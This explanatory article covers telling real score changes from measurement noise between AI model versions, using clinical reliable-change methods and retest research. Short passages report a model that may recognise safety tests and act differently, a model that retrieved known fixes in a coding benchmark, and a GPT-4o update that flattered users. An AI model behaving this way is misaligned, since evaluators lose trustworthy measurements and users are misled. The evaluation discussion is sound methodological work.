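# Telling real change from measurement noise between successive versions of an AI model

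## What a difference between two scores can mean

Developers of AI language models often release new versions, including small updates between major releases. Before a release, the developer and sometimes outside evaluators compare the new version's test scores with its predecessor's. Some tests measure skill, such as fixing faults in software, and others measure safety, such as whether the model refuses to help with a crime. The two versions' scores nearly always differ a little, and someone has to decide whether the model has changed or the difference is measurement noise. Clinical neuropsychologists face the same problem when they retest a patient's memory. One method they use is the reliable change index, which divides the change in score by the standard error of a difference between two scores.

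In an invented example, a safety test has 500 prompts, each a request that a model should decline or handle with care. The old version answers 480 of them safely, or 96.0%. The new version answers 473 safely, or 94.6%. What could explain the fall of 1.4 percentage points?

The difference could be due to chance, a change in test conditions between the two runs, or one version's familiarity with the test, or the model could really have become less safe. The totals alone do not show which explanation is right, or how many prompts changed between safe and unsafe. Seven may have gone from safe to unsafe with none going the other way, or several dozen may have moved in each direction, leaving a net change of seven. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, raises the same problem about a model whose rate of misaligned answers goes from 0.4%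 to 0.9%. Nobody can interpret such a rise without knowing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ.

### What goes into a score

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. A *version* is one fixed set of parameters together with the settings used to run it. The parameters may be those of a public release or of a checkpoint, a copy the developer saved partway through training. The settings include the standing instructions that precede every conversation and how much step-by-step reasoning the model does before it answers.

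Settings belong in the definition because they can change a safety result by themselves. Kaplan further trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same parameters gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A product name does not identify a version because, as Kaplan points out, providers update models under unchanged names.

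An *item* is one question, prompt or task in a test, so the test in the example has 500. A *grader* scores the answers, and it may be a program, a person or another AI model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs between them. Programs are fast and reproducible but mark down good answers that take an unexpected form. People are slow and expensive. AI graders can handle free text, but they may not give the same answer the same mark twice. Safety tests still rely heavily on AI graders, because no program can simply look up whether a reply was safe. For example, a reply may open with a refusal and then give half of the harmful instructions requested, and the total score depends on how the grader marks such replies.

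The model's output also varies. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Raising the *temperature* setting gives unlikely tokens a better chance, while at zero the software always picks the most likely token. If a refusing opening and a helpful one have similar probabilities, the random choice of an early token can determine whether the whole reply is a refusal or a helpful answer.

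A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The number of requests a server is handling can therefore change the results slightly, which is enough to swap two tokens that were almost tied. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, five times each at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 5 and 12% of the prompts got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full compliance) across the five runs,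 though the grader caused some of those differences.

### Observed scores and true scores

The 94.6% in the example is an *observed score*, the result of one particular run. The *true score* is the average the version would get if the evaluator could repeat the test endlessly under the same conditions. "True" is a technical term here. Even a badly designed test has a true score, which may have little to do with how safe the model is.

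Repeating an evaluation indefinitely can mean asking the same 500 prompts each time or drawing 500 new ones of the same kind. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across all similar questions "generalized accuracy". The difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether these particular prompts now get worse answers. Conclusions about dangerous requests in general are more uncertain, because the scores also depend on which prompts happened to be drawn.

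The *standard error* is the typical distance between an observed score and the true one. A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed score to 1.96 above it, the formula Anthropic gives in *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024). If evaluators built such intervals repeatedly, about 95% would contain the true score. But the interval accounts only for the random variation included in its calculation. If someone rewrote the grader's instructions between the two runs, each interval could be narrow and correct for its own conditions, and the comparison between them could still be misleading.

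A *false alarm* means concluding that the model has changed when it has not, and a *miss* means failing to detect a real change. Short tests are prone to misses because only a large change stands out from their noise.

### Four explanations for the fall

If chance produced the lower score, repeated runs of the old version would differ from one another by about as much as the two versions do. A researcher can check this by running one version two or more times and comparing the scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs of a safety benchmark on the same model at temperature 0.7. The results varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could have changed a researcher's interpretation.

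Changing the test conditions can shift a score by far more than 1.4 points. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested a single AI grader with 12 different sets of instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The instructions differed in structure, framing and wording, but across the six models in the study, surface wording accounted for most of the variation in the rate. The set of problems can also differ. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding test because of infrastructure trouble.

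To check whether new test conditions caused a drop in score, evaluators can rerun the old version under those conditions. If its score falls too, the conditions are to blame. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, therefore asks evaluators to keep scoring criteria and graders the same across a comparison, and to record the model version, the provider and all settings. Users can also easily mistake a change in conditions for a change in the model. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in products built around the model. The model's API was unaffected.

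Familiarity with the test items usually raises a score, but it could explain a fall if the old version had seen some of the 500 prompts in training and the new one had not. If familiarity raised a model's score, the model will score lower on new items than on published ones of equal difficulty. The best evidence of this therefore comes from alternate forms, which are second tests that measure the same thing with different items. A model can also find the answers during the test. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, audited runs of SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs. In 63% of its successes, the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix rather than working it out. With the project's history sealed and internet access restricted, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

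On safety tests, the worry is more that the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Cues in a prompt may change its behavior, and NAAIMES warns that a model may have recognized a test even if nothing in its output mentions one. The new version may have scored 1.4 points lower because it recognized fewer of the prompts as tests, even if it treats real users exactly as the old one did. Repeating the same 500 prompts would not reveal this, so evaluators need prompts that look less like a test, or observations of the model in use.

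A real change should reappear when the evaluator repeats the runs under identical conditions, and it should show on new prompts as well as old ones. Comparing results item by item can sometimes reveal it too. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compares successive generations on matched combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. In 310 combinations, the older Qwen3.5-27B caused at least one security compromise and its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, caused none in four runs. The reverse happened in only five combinations. For Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the counts were 227 and seven. Chance does not produce such lopsided counts, although they don't show which part of the training was responsible.

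Smaller updates may not move all items in the same direction. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which applies the reliable change index to updates of two small models, finds a modest overall gain made up of items that reliably improved and items that reliably got worse. So a mix of gains and losses does not rule out a real change. A fall in a safety score can also have more than one cause. The new version could be slightly less safe, and a stricter grader could account for the rest of the fall.

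### Capability and behavior

A real change in score can reflect a change in *capability*, which is what a model can do, or in *behavior*, which is what it does when asked. In 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm it. The March and June versions of GPT-4 had each judged whether 500 numbers were prime, and the June version did far worse. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". Both versions were guessing rather than checking, and their usual guess had changed from "prime" to "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change looked like a collapse in mathematical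 ability.

Their explanation is that most capability comes from pretraining, a long and expensive first stage, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring out a capability or suppress it. Frequent updates to one pretrained model will therefore tend to change its behavior more than its capability. The argument is weaker for a successor with new pretraining, which may differ in both capability and behavior.

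Scores for capabilities and tendencies also have to be read differently. More capability generally means more success, but Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a propensity, their word for a tendency to behave in a certain way, can be too strong as well as too weak. Refusal is a likely example, since a model that refused everything would be useless even though it would score 100% on the 500 harmful prompts.

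The 500-prompt test measures behavior, so its lower score doesn't show that the new version knows more about causing harm. But capability can still affect the score, because a grader may pass a reply as safe when the model tried to help and got the chemistry wrong. A more capable version that was no more willing to help would then lose points for getting the chemistry right. Behavior can also affect scores on capability tests, where a refusal or a badly formatted answer can look like a lack of skill.

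### What false alarms and misses cost

For a safety score, a false alarm typically wastes time. The developer holds back a sound version, looks for a fault that isn't there, and may retrain the model unnecessarily. A miss exposes users to the fault. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Adding more items of the same kind to the tests would not have helped, because they measured other things.

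The harm from misreading a difference between capability scores depends on how the scores are used. If a developer misses a decline in an ordinary skill, customers have an irritating, worse product until someone notices, but the developer can reverse the change. InfoQ (2026) reports that in the Claude Code case, Anthropic's internal tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from a change to the model's instructions. If a reported gain isn't real, it can lead researchers to pursue the wrong method or persuade a buyer to switch for no benefit.

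When the capability is dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computers, missing a rise is a more serious error than a false alarm. The developer may release the model without the protections it needs, whereas a false alarm leads to unnecessary precautions. OpenAI says in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that its capability measurements inform deployment and safety decisions, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the test that Cursor audited, are broken.

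An evaluator with a fixed set of results cannot reduce both missed declines and false alarms at once. Treating every drop in score as real catches more real declines but also blocks more releases that are no worse than the previous version, while requiring strong evidence has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the evaluator needs better measurements, from more test items, repeated runs or a more consistent grader.

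## How clinicians test whether one person's score has changed

A neuropsychologist who retests a patient usually has two scores, one from before an operation or illness and one from after it. Two scores cannot show how much that patient's results vary by chance, so the clinician estimates this from a group of people who took the same test twice. The common methods all do this, but they differ in the score they predict for a patient whose condition has stayed the same and in how they measure the noise around that score.

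### The reliable change index

The best-known method comes from psychotherapy research. Jacobson and Truax (1991) objected in *Clinical Significance* that comparing group averages does not show how much individual clients differ in their response. They wanted an index that a therapist could calculate for one client.

The derivation treats an observed score as the person's true score plus an error, and assumes that the errors have nothing to do with the true scores or with one another. The variance of the observed scores in a group (the square of their standard deviation, SD) is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. The *reliability coefficient*, r, is the true scores' share of that total. If r is 0.90, stable differences between people account for 90% of the variance and error for the other 10%. The typical error in a single score, the *standard error of measurement*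 (SEM), is therefore

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

A patient who has not changed has the same true score both times. It cancels out when the clinician subtracts one score from the other, leaving only the difference between two errors. The variances of independent errors add, so this difference has twice the variance of one error, and its standard error is

SEdiff = √2 × SEM

The reliable change index (RCI) is then

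RCI = (second score − first score) ÷ SEdiff

A hypothetical memory test has a mean of 100, an SD of 15 and a reliability of 0.90. Its SEM is 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points, and the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points. A patient whose score falls from 100 to 92 has an index of −8 ÷ 6.7, or −1.19.

If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of unchanged people will have an index between −1.96 and 1.96, and 90% will have one between −1.645 and 1.645. Jacobson and Truax used 1.96. Neuropsychologists often use 1.645, as in *Long‐term memory trajectories in seizure‐free patients following epilepsy surgery for hippocampal sclerosis*. The patient's index of −1.19 passes neither cutoff; the score would have had to fall by more than 11.0 points (90%) or 13.1 points (95%). Some papers, such as *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (Evans, 2025), call that number of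 points the RCI, so a published "RCI" may be a ratio or a threshold.

*Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* (Huang, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser cutoff of 1.0, which about 32% of unchanged people would pass. Using several tests at once also increases the chance of a false alarm. *Mindfulness for the self‐management of negative coping, rumination and fears of compassion* reports that 82% of participants changed reliably on at least one measure. With eight independent measures, roughly as many as the paper lists, about a third of unchanged people would pass the 95% cutoff on at least one.

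Jacobson and Truax write that when the index is above 1.96, the second score likely reflects real change. The calculation supports a weaker claim, because it gives only the share of unchanged people who pass the cutoff. The share of people passing the cutoff who are unchanged also depends on how common real change is. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have truly declined by 11 points on the invented test. The 90% cutoff will mark about five of them as worse, along with four or five of the 90 who have not changed.

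### What the reliability coefficient measures

Researchers estimate r in two main ways. *Test–retest reliability* is the correlation between scores from the same people tested twice, some time apart. If true scores don't change and the errors are independent and equally large on both occasions, this correlation equals r. *Internal consistency*, usually reported as Cronbach's alpha, can be calculated from a single sitting. It is high when people who do well on some items also do well on the others.

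The two estimates differ because they include different sources of error. A bad night's sleep lowers a person's performance on every item in a sitting. Alpha treats this like a stable difference between people, so it tends to be higher than test–retest reliability and to give a smaller SEM. Test–retest reliability treats such day-to-day swings as error. But if months pass between sittings, some people really change, which lowers the correlation and makes the index too likely to miss real change.

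Small differences in r matter because the formula uses 1 − r. Hagen, Landrø and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of Long-Term Improvement Following Cognitive Remediation*, used a questionnaire on everyday planning and self-control with a one-month retest reliability of 0.94 and an alpha of 0.96. They used the retest figure, so a participant's score had to improve by 13 points to count as reliable change. With alpha, 10 or 11 points would have been enough. The retest figure was the right choice because their participants' two scores also came from different days. It is unclear which figure the mindfulness article used, because its formula contains α, the usual symbol for internal consistency, but its text describes test–retest reliability.

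The reliability coefficient, r, also depends heavily on how widely true scores vary among the people tested. For this reason, Temkin (2004), in *Standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, warns against combining a published r with the standard deviation of a different sample. On the invented test, the same measurement error in a more uniform group with an SD of 10 would give an r of 0.775. A clinician who combined that r with the general population's SD of 15 would get a standard error of the difference of 10.1 instead of 6.7, and would miss many real declines.

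Hinton-Bayre (2004) suggests a reliability of at least 0.90 for decisions about individuals, and considers intervals from tests below 0.70 often too wide for clinical use. Many tests fall short of that. In *Assessing Cognitive Change and Quality of Life 12 Months After Epilepsy Surgery*, Conradi, Behrens and colleagues (2020) report retest reliabilities mostly below 0.60 for patients who had brain surgery between the two tests, which were a median of 18 months apart. Reliability was 0.46 for total recall of a repeated word list, on which patients averaged 54 words with an SD of 9.5. By the standard formula, a patient would have to lose more than 16 words to pass the 90% cutoff.

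### Subtracting the practice effect

People often do better the second time they take a test, because they remember some items or know what to expect. A patient whose memory has worsened may therefore get the same score as before. In 1993 Gordon Chelune and colleagues, who were studying epilepsy surgery, proposed subtracting the average gain of a control group:

Adjusted RCI = (patient's change − controls' mean change) ÷ SEdiff

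If controls gain 5 points on the invented memory test, the patient who fell from 100 to 92 is 13 points below the expected 105. The adjusted index is −13 ÷ 6.7, or −1.94. This passes the 90% cutoff, which the unadjusted −1.19 did not, but falls just short of the 95% cutoff.

*Longitudinal neurobehavioral profiles in children and young adults* applies the same correction to the interval instead of the index, adding the mean practice gain to both ends of the range of chance changes. On the invented test, this moves the 90% range from between −11 and +11 points to between −6 and +16. A fall of 7 points then counts as a decline, while a gain has to reach 17 points to count as an improvement.

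The result depends on the control group. Chelune's group used epilepsy patients who had not had surgery, so the illness affected both groups' scores. Huang and colleagues used 25 healthy volunteers. With so few people, the mean gain of 5 points in the example would have a standard error of 1.3 points. Conradi and colleagues calculated their norms from surgical patients to allow for the general effects of surgery, but the mean change they subtract may include some of the harm a clinician wants to detect. For verbal memory, they reduced this risk by using only patients who had surgery on the side of the brain less involved in language.

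Anyone calculating these indices should check the formula against Jacobson and Truax's example, in which an SD of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80 give a standard error of the difference of 4.74. The glossary entry *Reliable Change Index (RCI)* notes that the first paper on the index, in 1984, had the formula wrong, and that its authors immediately acknowledged the correction. Conradi and colleagues print an error term with 2 where √2 belongs, and then subtract the practice effect from it. On the invented test this would give 4.5 instead of 6.7, so every change would look about 50% larger. The form √(2 × SEM²) is also easy to misread. The root must cover the whole product, and taking the root of the 2 alone gives 31.8 on the same test.

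### Regression to the mean

The original index and Chelune's version use the same expected change whatever a person's first score. But people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average on a retest, a pattern called *regression to the mean*. Someone who scores 130 on the invented test is more likely to have had good luck than bad, because more people have true scores a little below 130 than a little above it. That luck does not carry over to the retest. With a reliability of 0.90 and no practice effect, people who scored 130 will average 127 on the retest, and people who scored 70 will average 73.

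Jacobson and Truax knew about this. Elsewhere in their paper they estimate a client's true score by pulling the observed score toward the group mean, but their index makes no such correction. Also in 1993, A. John McSweeny and colleagues published a method that does. They fitted a straight line to the controls' results, used it to predict a patient's second score from the first, and compared the prediction with the actual score:

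Predicted second score = a + b × first score

Index = (actual − predicted) ÷ SEE

Here b is the line's slope and a is its intercept. SEE, the standard error of estimate, is the typical distance between the controls' actual and predicted scores. It equals the SD of the second scores times √(1 − r²).

On the invented test, with an SD of 15 at both sittings, the slope is 0.90, the intercept is 15 and the SEE is 6.5. For a patient who first scored 120, the regression predicts a retest score of 123. Chelune's method predicts 125 because it adds the full practice gain without allowing for regression to the mean. If the patient scores 110 on the retest, the adjusted index is −15 ÷ 6.7, or −2.24, and the regression index is −13 ÷ 6.5, or −1.99. Both are beyond the 95% cutoff, though the regression index only barely is.

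For other patients the choice of method changes the verdict:

| First and second score | Unadjusted RCI | Practice-adjusted RCI | Regression method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 92 | −1.19 | −1.94 | −1.99 |
| 120, then 110 | −1.49 | −2.24 | −1.99 |
| 130, then 122 | −1.19 | −1.94 | −1.53 |
| 80, then 75 | −0.75 | −1.49 | −1.84 |

At the 90% cutoff, only the practice-adjusted index marks the patient who started at 130 as worse, and only the regression method marks the patient who started at 80 as worse. If scores are normally distributed, the adjusted index wrongly marks 11% of unchanged people who start at 130 as worse, but fewer than 2% of those who start at 70. Its overall false-alarm rate is correct only because these high and low rates average out across the group.

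A regression line fitted to healthy controls pulls predictions toward the healthy average, which may be wrong for a patient whose illness has kept their scores low for years. Researchers can add predictors such as age and intelligence, but they need enough controls to estimate each one's effect. Hinton-Bayre had retest data on 43 young athletes and judged that too few for more than one predictor. Conradi and colleagues used a stepwise procedure to choose among five predictors besides the first score. They had data on 47 patients, and on about half that number for some tests. Agreement between their regression norms and their practice-adjusted RCIs was moderate on average but ranged from slight to almost perfect across tests.

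### The dispute over the error term

Jacobson and Truax's formula uses only the SD of the first scores, which works if scores are equally spread out at both sittings. When the spread changes, researchers disagree about what to divide the change by. Maassen (2004), in *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, argues for keeping Jacobson and Truax's approach but using the SDs from both sittings. Temkin and her colleagues instead use the SD of the change scores in people who should not have changed. The table shows the results for the patient who fell from 100 to 92, with a practice gain of 5, if the controls' SD rises from 15 at the first test to 18 at the second.

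| Error term | Formula | Value | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and Truax | √[2 × SD₁² × (1 − r)] | 6.7 | −1.94 |
| Maassen | √[(SD₁² + SD₂²) × (1 − r)] | 7.4 | −1.75 |
| Temkin | √[SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂] | 7.9 | −1.64 |

The patient's change falls just short of the 90% cutoff of 1.645 under Temkin's formula but counts as a decline under the other two. The square of Temkin's term exceeds the square of Maassen's by r × (SD₁ − SD₂)². The two terms are therefore equal when the spread of scores stays the same, and the difference between them grows as the spread changes, especially on reliable tests.

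The algebra reflects a disagreement about how to treat gains from practice. If scores are more spread out on the retest, some people probably gained more from practice than others. In the classical theory that Maassen follows, a person's practice gain is part of the true change, so only measurement error belongs in the denominator. Temkin replies that nobody knows an individual patient's practice gain, so a clinician can subtract only the average, and the variation around that average remains in the result as noise. Hinton-Bayre describes the choice as whether to test if the change is unusual for that person or if the person is unusual.

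Temkin tested the two formulas on simulated scores modelled on a timed touch-based puzzle test, whose standard deviation had differed between sittings (0.49 and 0.33, with a correlation of 0.83). A 90% interval should flag about 100 of 1,000 people with no true change. Her formula flagged 104 and Maassen's flagged 175. By the classical definition, many of the extra 71 are not errors, because their practice gains really were unusual. But a clinician looking for brain damage would be wrong to say they had declined or improved, so Temkin's formula suits that purpose better. She simulated normally distributed scores, but Hinton-Bayre points out that real scores on this test are plainly skewed, so neither formula would give the right rate. He suggests reading the cutoffs directly from the spread of the controls' changes.

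The choice between Temkin's and Maassen's error terms seldom matters much. Among Hinton-Bayre's athletes, who took three tests twice within two weeks, the two terms differed by less than 4%. The results differed on only one test, where five athletes counted as changed with Temkin's term and seven with Maassen's. The two extra athletes each had an index of 1.649, just over the cutoff. *Deriving Reliable Change Statistics from Test–Retest Normative Data* (Hinton-Bayre, 2010) found that the methods disagree in predictable circumstances, such as when a patient starts far from the controls' average or the controls' spread changes, but reported no consensus on which to prefer. Researchers still use versions of Maassen's term, for example in *Social cognitive training among individuals with schizophrenia*.

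Temkin's other advice, which is easier to accept, is to take the mean, the spread and the correlation from one sample of people whose circumstances rule out real change, because any real change in the sample would make the noise look larger than it is. Her group used healthy volunteers, friends of people with head injuries, and patients whose injuries had spared the head. Evaluators of AI models can rule out real change more directly by rerunning an unchanged version.

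### Change that matters to the patient

A change can be reliable and still be too small to matter. If the invented memory test had a reliability of 0.99, a fall of 4 points would pass the 90% cutoff, though the patient might notice no difference in daily life. Jacobson and Truax therefore also required that, for a change to be *clinically significant*, the client should finish closer to people who are well than to people who need treatment.

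In their example, troubled clients average 40 on a scale and well-functioning people average 60, both with an SD of 7.5. If the cutoff for recovery is the halfway point, 50, a client who rises from 32.5 to 47.5 has improved but not recovered. The client's RCI is 3.16, far beyond noise, but the score is still on the troubled side of the cutoff. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 crosses the cutoff without having changed reliably. A stricter cutoff of 55 lies two standard deviations above the troubled average. A more lenient one of 45 lies two below the well-functioning average, and by that cutoff the first client has recovered.

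When Jacobson and Truax applied both requirements to one questionnaire from 30 couples after marital therapy, 33% had recovered, 30% had improved without recovering, and 37% had done neither. But the final scores contain error too, and 14 couples finished within about 10 points of the recovery cutoff, close enough for that error to have put them on the wrong side. Setting those couples aside as unclassifiable left only 20% of the sample clearly recovered.

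Recovery is a poor standard for some patients. Jacobson and Truax say that it is too strict for schizophrenia and autism. It can also be too lenient when a clinician is looking for decline. The patient who fell from 120 to 110 still scores above average, but may have lost an ability that their job depends on. Clinicians can instead use the *minimal clinically important difference*, which is the smallest change on a questionnaire that patients themselves consider important.

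Conradi and colleagues used such thresholds to test whether the declines their indices detected after epilepsy surgery mattered to patients. Patients whose verbal memory had declined had about one-eleventh the odds of an important improvement in quality of life, after adjustment for other factors. The study had only 47 patients, so the size of that effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that the declines did matter.

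An imprecise test can also miss a loss that the patient clearly feels. If the memory test had a reliability of 0.70, a patient could lose 19 points, more than a full standard deviation, without passing the 90% cutoff on the unadjusted index.

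## What retesting people shows about practice and alternate forms

The invented memory test had a practice gain of 5 points, a third of its standard deviation. Real gains are often about that size or a little smaller. *Scoring Higher the Second Time Around* (Calamia, Markon and Tranel, 2012) combined nearly 1,600 estimates of how average scores change when people retake common neuropsychological tests. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) reports that those gains ranged from 0.16 to 0.34 standard deviations across areas of ability, or 2.4 to 5.1 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15.

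Gains of this size are small beside the 11-point cutoff on the invented test, but ignoring them makes real losses harder to detect. Suppose a patient has truly lost 11 points and practice adds back 4.5. Correcting for practice raises the clinician's chance of detecting the loss from 25% to 50%.

### Differences between tests

Scharfen and colleagues pooled 68 studies in which 3,281 healthy people aged 12 to 70 retook tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They left out groups that did any training or other organized activity between tests. Scores rose by an average of 0.28 standard deviations at the second test, after about eight weeks, but the gain depended on the task.

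| Task | What the person does | Gain at second test | Gain at third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation span | Repeats a list in a new order, such as backward | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Running span | Recalls the end of a list of unknown length | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| N-back | Says whether an item matches the one *n* places earlier | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Complex span | Memorizes items while solving other problems | 0.28 | 0.42 |
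| Memory updating | Keeps changing remembered items as instructed | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Coordination | Watches a changing display for a set pattern | 0.41 | 0.72 |

*Gains are in standard deviations, measured from the first test.*

Scharfen and colleagues suggest that scores on transformation span tasks rise least with retesting because many people already know such tasks from intelligence tests. Scores on memory updating tasks may rise more partly because the studies mostly reused the same form. Even after allowing for the time between tests, the researchers expect true gains to range from 0.07 to 0.50, so a clinician cannot safely apply one test's correction to another.

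The benefit of having taken a test before also depends on the ability being tested. In *Test Experience Effects in Longitudinal Comparisons of Adult Cognitive Functioning*, Salthouse compared people taking a test for the second time with people of the same age taking it for the first, which keeps the effects of aging between the two tests out of the estimate. Experience helped more on memory and reasoning than on vocabulary and speed.

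### Repetition, delay and age

Scores keep rising after the second test. In the working-memory studies, people scored 0.51 standard deviations above their first score at the third test and 0.81 above it at the fourth. Those figures come from different sets of studies, and the gains between consecutive tests were smaller: 0.18 from the second to the third and 0.21 from the third to the fourth. Further gains after the fourth test were not distinguishable from zero, though few studies went that far. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) covered a wider range of abilities and 153,185 people, and found no further gain after the third test.

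By contrast, Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018) found in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* that people kept getting faster over four sittings without leveling off, especially on complex tasks.

The right correction depends on how many times a patient has taken the test. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* followed surgical patients and used a comparison group that had no operation to set separate corrections at one, two and six months. It keeps the correction constant from the fourth test onward. If scores rise until the fourth test, giving patients one or two practice sessions before the real baseline, as is also commonly suggested, would not remove all of the gain.

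Waiting longer between tests also reduces the practice gain, but nobody knows how long it takes to disappear. The working-memory gains shrank by about 0.005 standard deviations a week, from 0.32 for an immediate retest to roughly 0.19 after six months. At that rate they would reach zero at 64 weeks, but half of the groups had retaken the test within three weeks, so this estimate extends far beyond most of the data. Other estimates of the time needed range from about two to thirteen years.

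Older people seem to gain slightly less from retesting. The working-memory studies predict a gain of 0.30 at age 20 and 0.24 at age 65. That difference could be due to chance, and the studies included few people between 40 and 60. Salthouse and the wider review of cognitive tests both found clearer effects of age.

### Remembering items and learning the test

A retest gain in something as broad as working memory more likely comes from people being less anxious and already understanding the instructions than from an improvement in the ability itself, since one sitting is very little training. If nerves and confusion lowered the first score, the second may be the better measure.

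People also remember particular questions and find tricks that work only on that test, which makes the second score a worse measure. Scharfen and colleagues describe a study in which retest scores on an ability test reflected general ability less, and memory more, than first scores did, as one would expect if some people were recalling answers. In another study, more people grouped locations together or turned words into mental pictures on the retest than on the first test. These strategies also help with new items, whereas remembering an answer helps only when the same item is repeated. For AI models, the nearest counterpart to remembering items is contamination, where the training data contain the test's questions or answers.

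### What alternate forms remove

An alternate form has new items, so it should remove the gain from remembering items and leave the gain from knowing how to take the test. Most reviews find smaller gains with alternate forms. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) found this for tests of cognitive ability.

On working-memory tests, though, alternate forms made almost no difference to how much people improved on retesting. They gained 0.32 standard deviations with the same form and 0.30 with a different one. One reason may be that few people would remember a random string of digits for weeks. A second form also often uses the same digits or letters in a different order.

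The comparison is also imprecise. Nearly half of the 234 results came from studies that did not say which kind of form they used, and the tasks tested with the same form were mostly different from those tested with alternate forms. Alternate forms could have removed as much as half of the gain or increased it slightly, going by the reported standard errors. The result doesn't show that alternate forms are useless for tasks such as recalling a story, where a person could remember the plot.

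Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, avoided the problem of comparing different tasks by randomly assigning 960 people to five combinations of retest form and test format. Everyone took four ability tests twice, about a month apart. The pattern of gains best fitted the explanation that people learn while taking the test. Making the first test adaptive, so that a computer chose each item based on the person's earlier answers, substantially reduced the gains. This suggests that gains can depend on the design of the first test as well as on whether the second has new items.

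Alternate forms can also add error. Suppose the second form of the invented memory test is 3 points harder than the first, and nobody has noticed. Unchanged patients will score 3 points lower than expected, and the 90% cutoff will mark about 12% of them as worse instead of 5%. Even if two forms are equally hard on average, some people will find one of them easier. If this lowers the correlation between sittings from 0.90 to 0.85, a patient's score has to fall by 13.5 points rather than 11.0 to pass the cutoff. When people remember little of a test's items from the first sitting, reusing the same form and subtracting the average gain may work better.

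Researchers can test whether two forms are equally hard by giving half the people form A first and the other half form B first, which is called counterbalancing. *Equivalence and practice effect of alternate forms for Malay version*, a study of a word-list memory test in nursing students, gave everyone the forms in the same order. With a fixed order, a rise in scores could come from practice or from an easier second list, and a harder second list could hide a practice gain. Makers of AI benchmarks have the same problem when they replace old questions with new ones.

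### Tests that are too easy

A test can also be unreliable because most people get nearly everything right. In *A Test for the Assessment of Pragmatic Abilities and Cognitive Substrates (APACS)*, Arcara and Bambini (2016) tested how 119 healthy Italian adults understood and used language in context. In the Narratives task, people listened to short stories based on news articles and answered questions about them. The average score was 53.4 out of 56. When 19 people repeated the task two weeks later, their two scores correlated at only 0.19.

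Near the top of a scale, the stable differences between people are so small that one or two careless answers can change their ranking. Practice narrows these differences further, because someone who scored 50 can gain 6 points, while someone already at the maximum of 56 can't improve. The average rose by 1.47 points on the retest, and Arcara and Bambini attribute the low correlation to this gain and the ceiling effect. With 19 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.6, but even that would be too low for decisions about individuals.

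Retest correlation can be high even when the average score is nearly perfect. On the Description task, at least three-quarters of the healthy adults scored the maximum of 48, yet the retest correlation was 0.91. A correlation like that may depend on very few people. If 17 of the 19 adults scored 48 both times and the other two scored 45 both times, the correlation would be 1.0.

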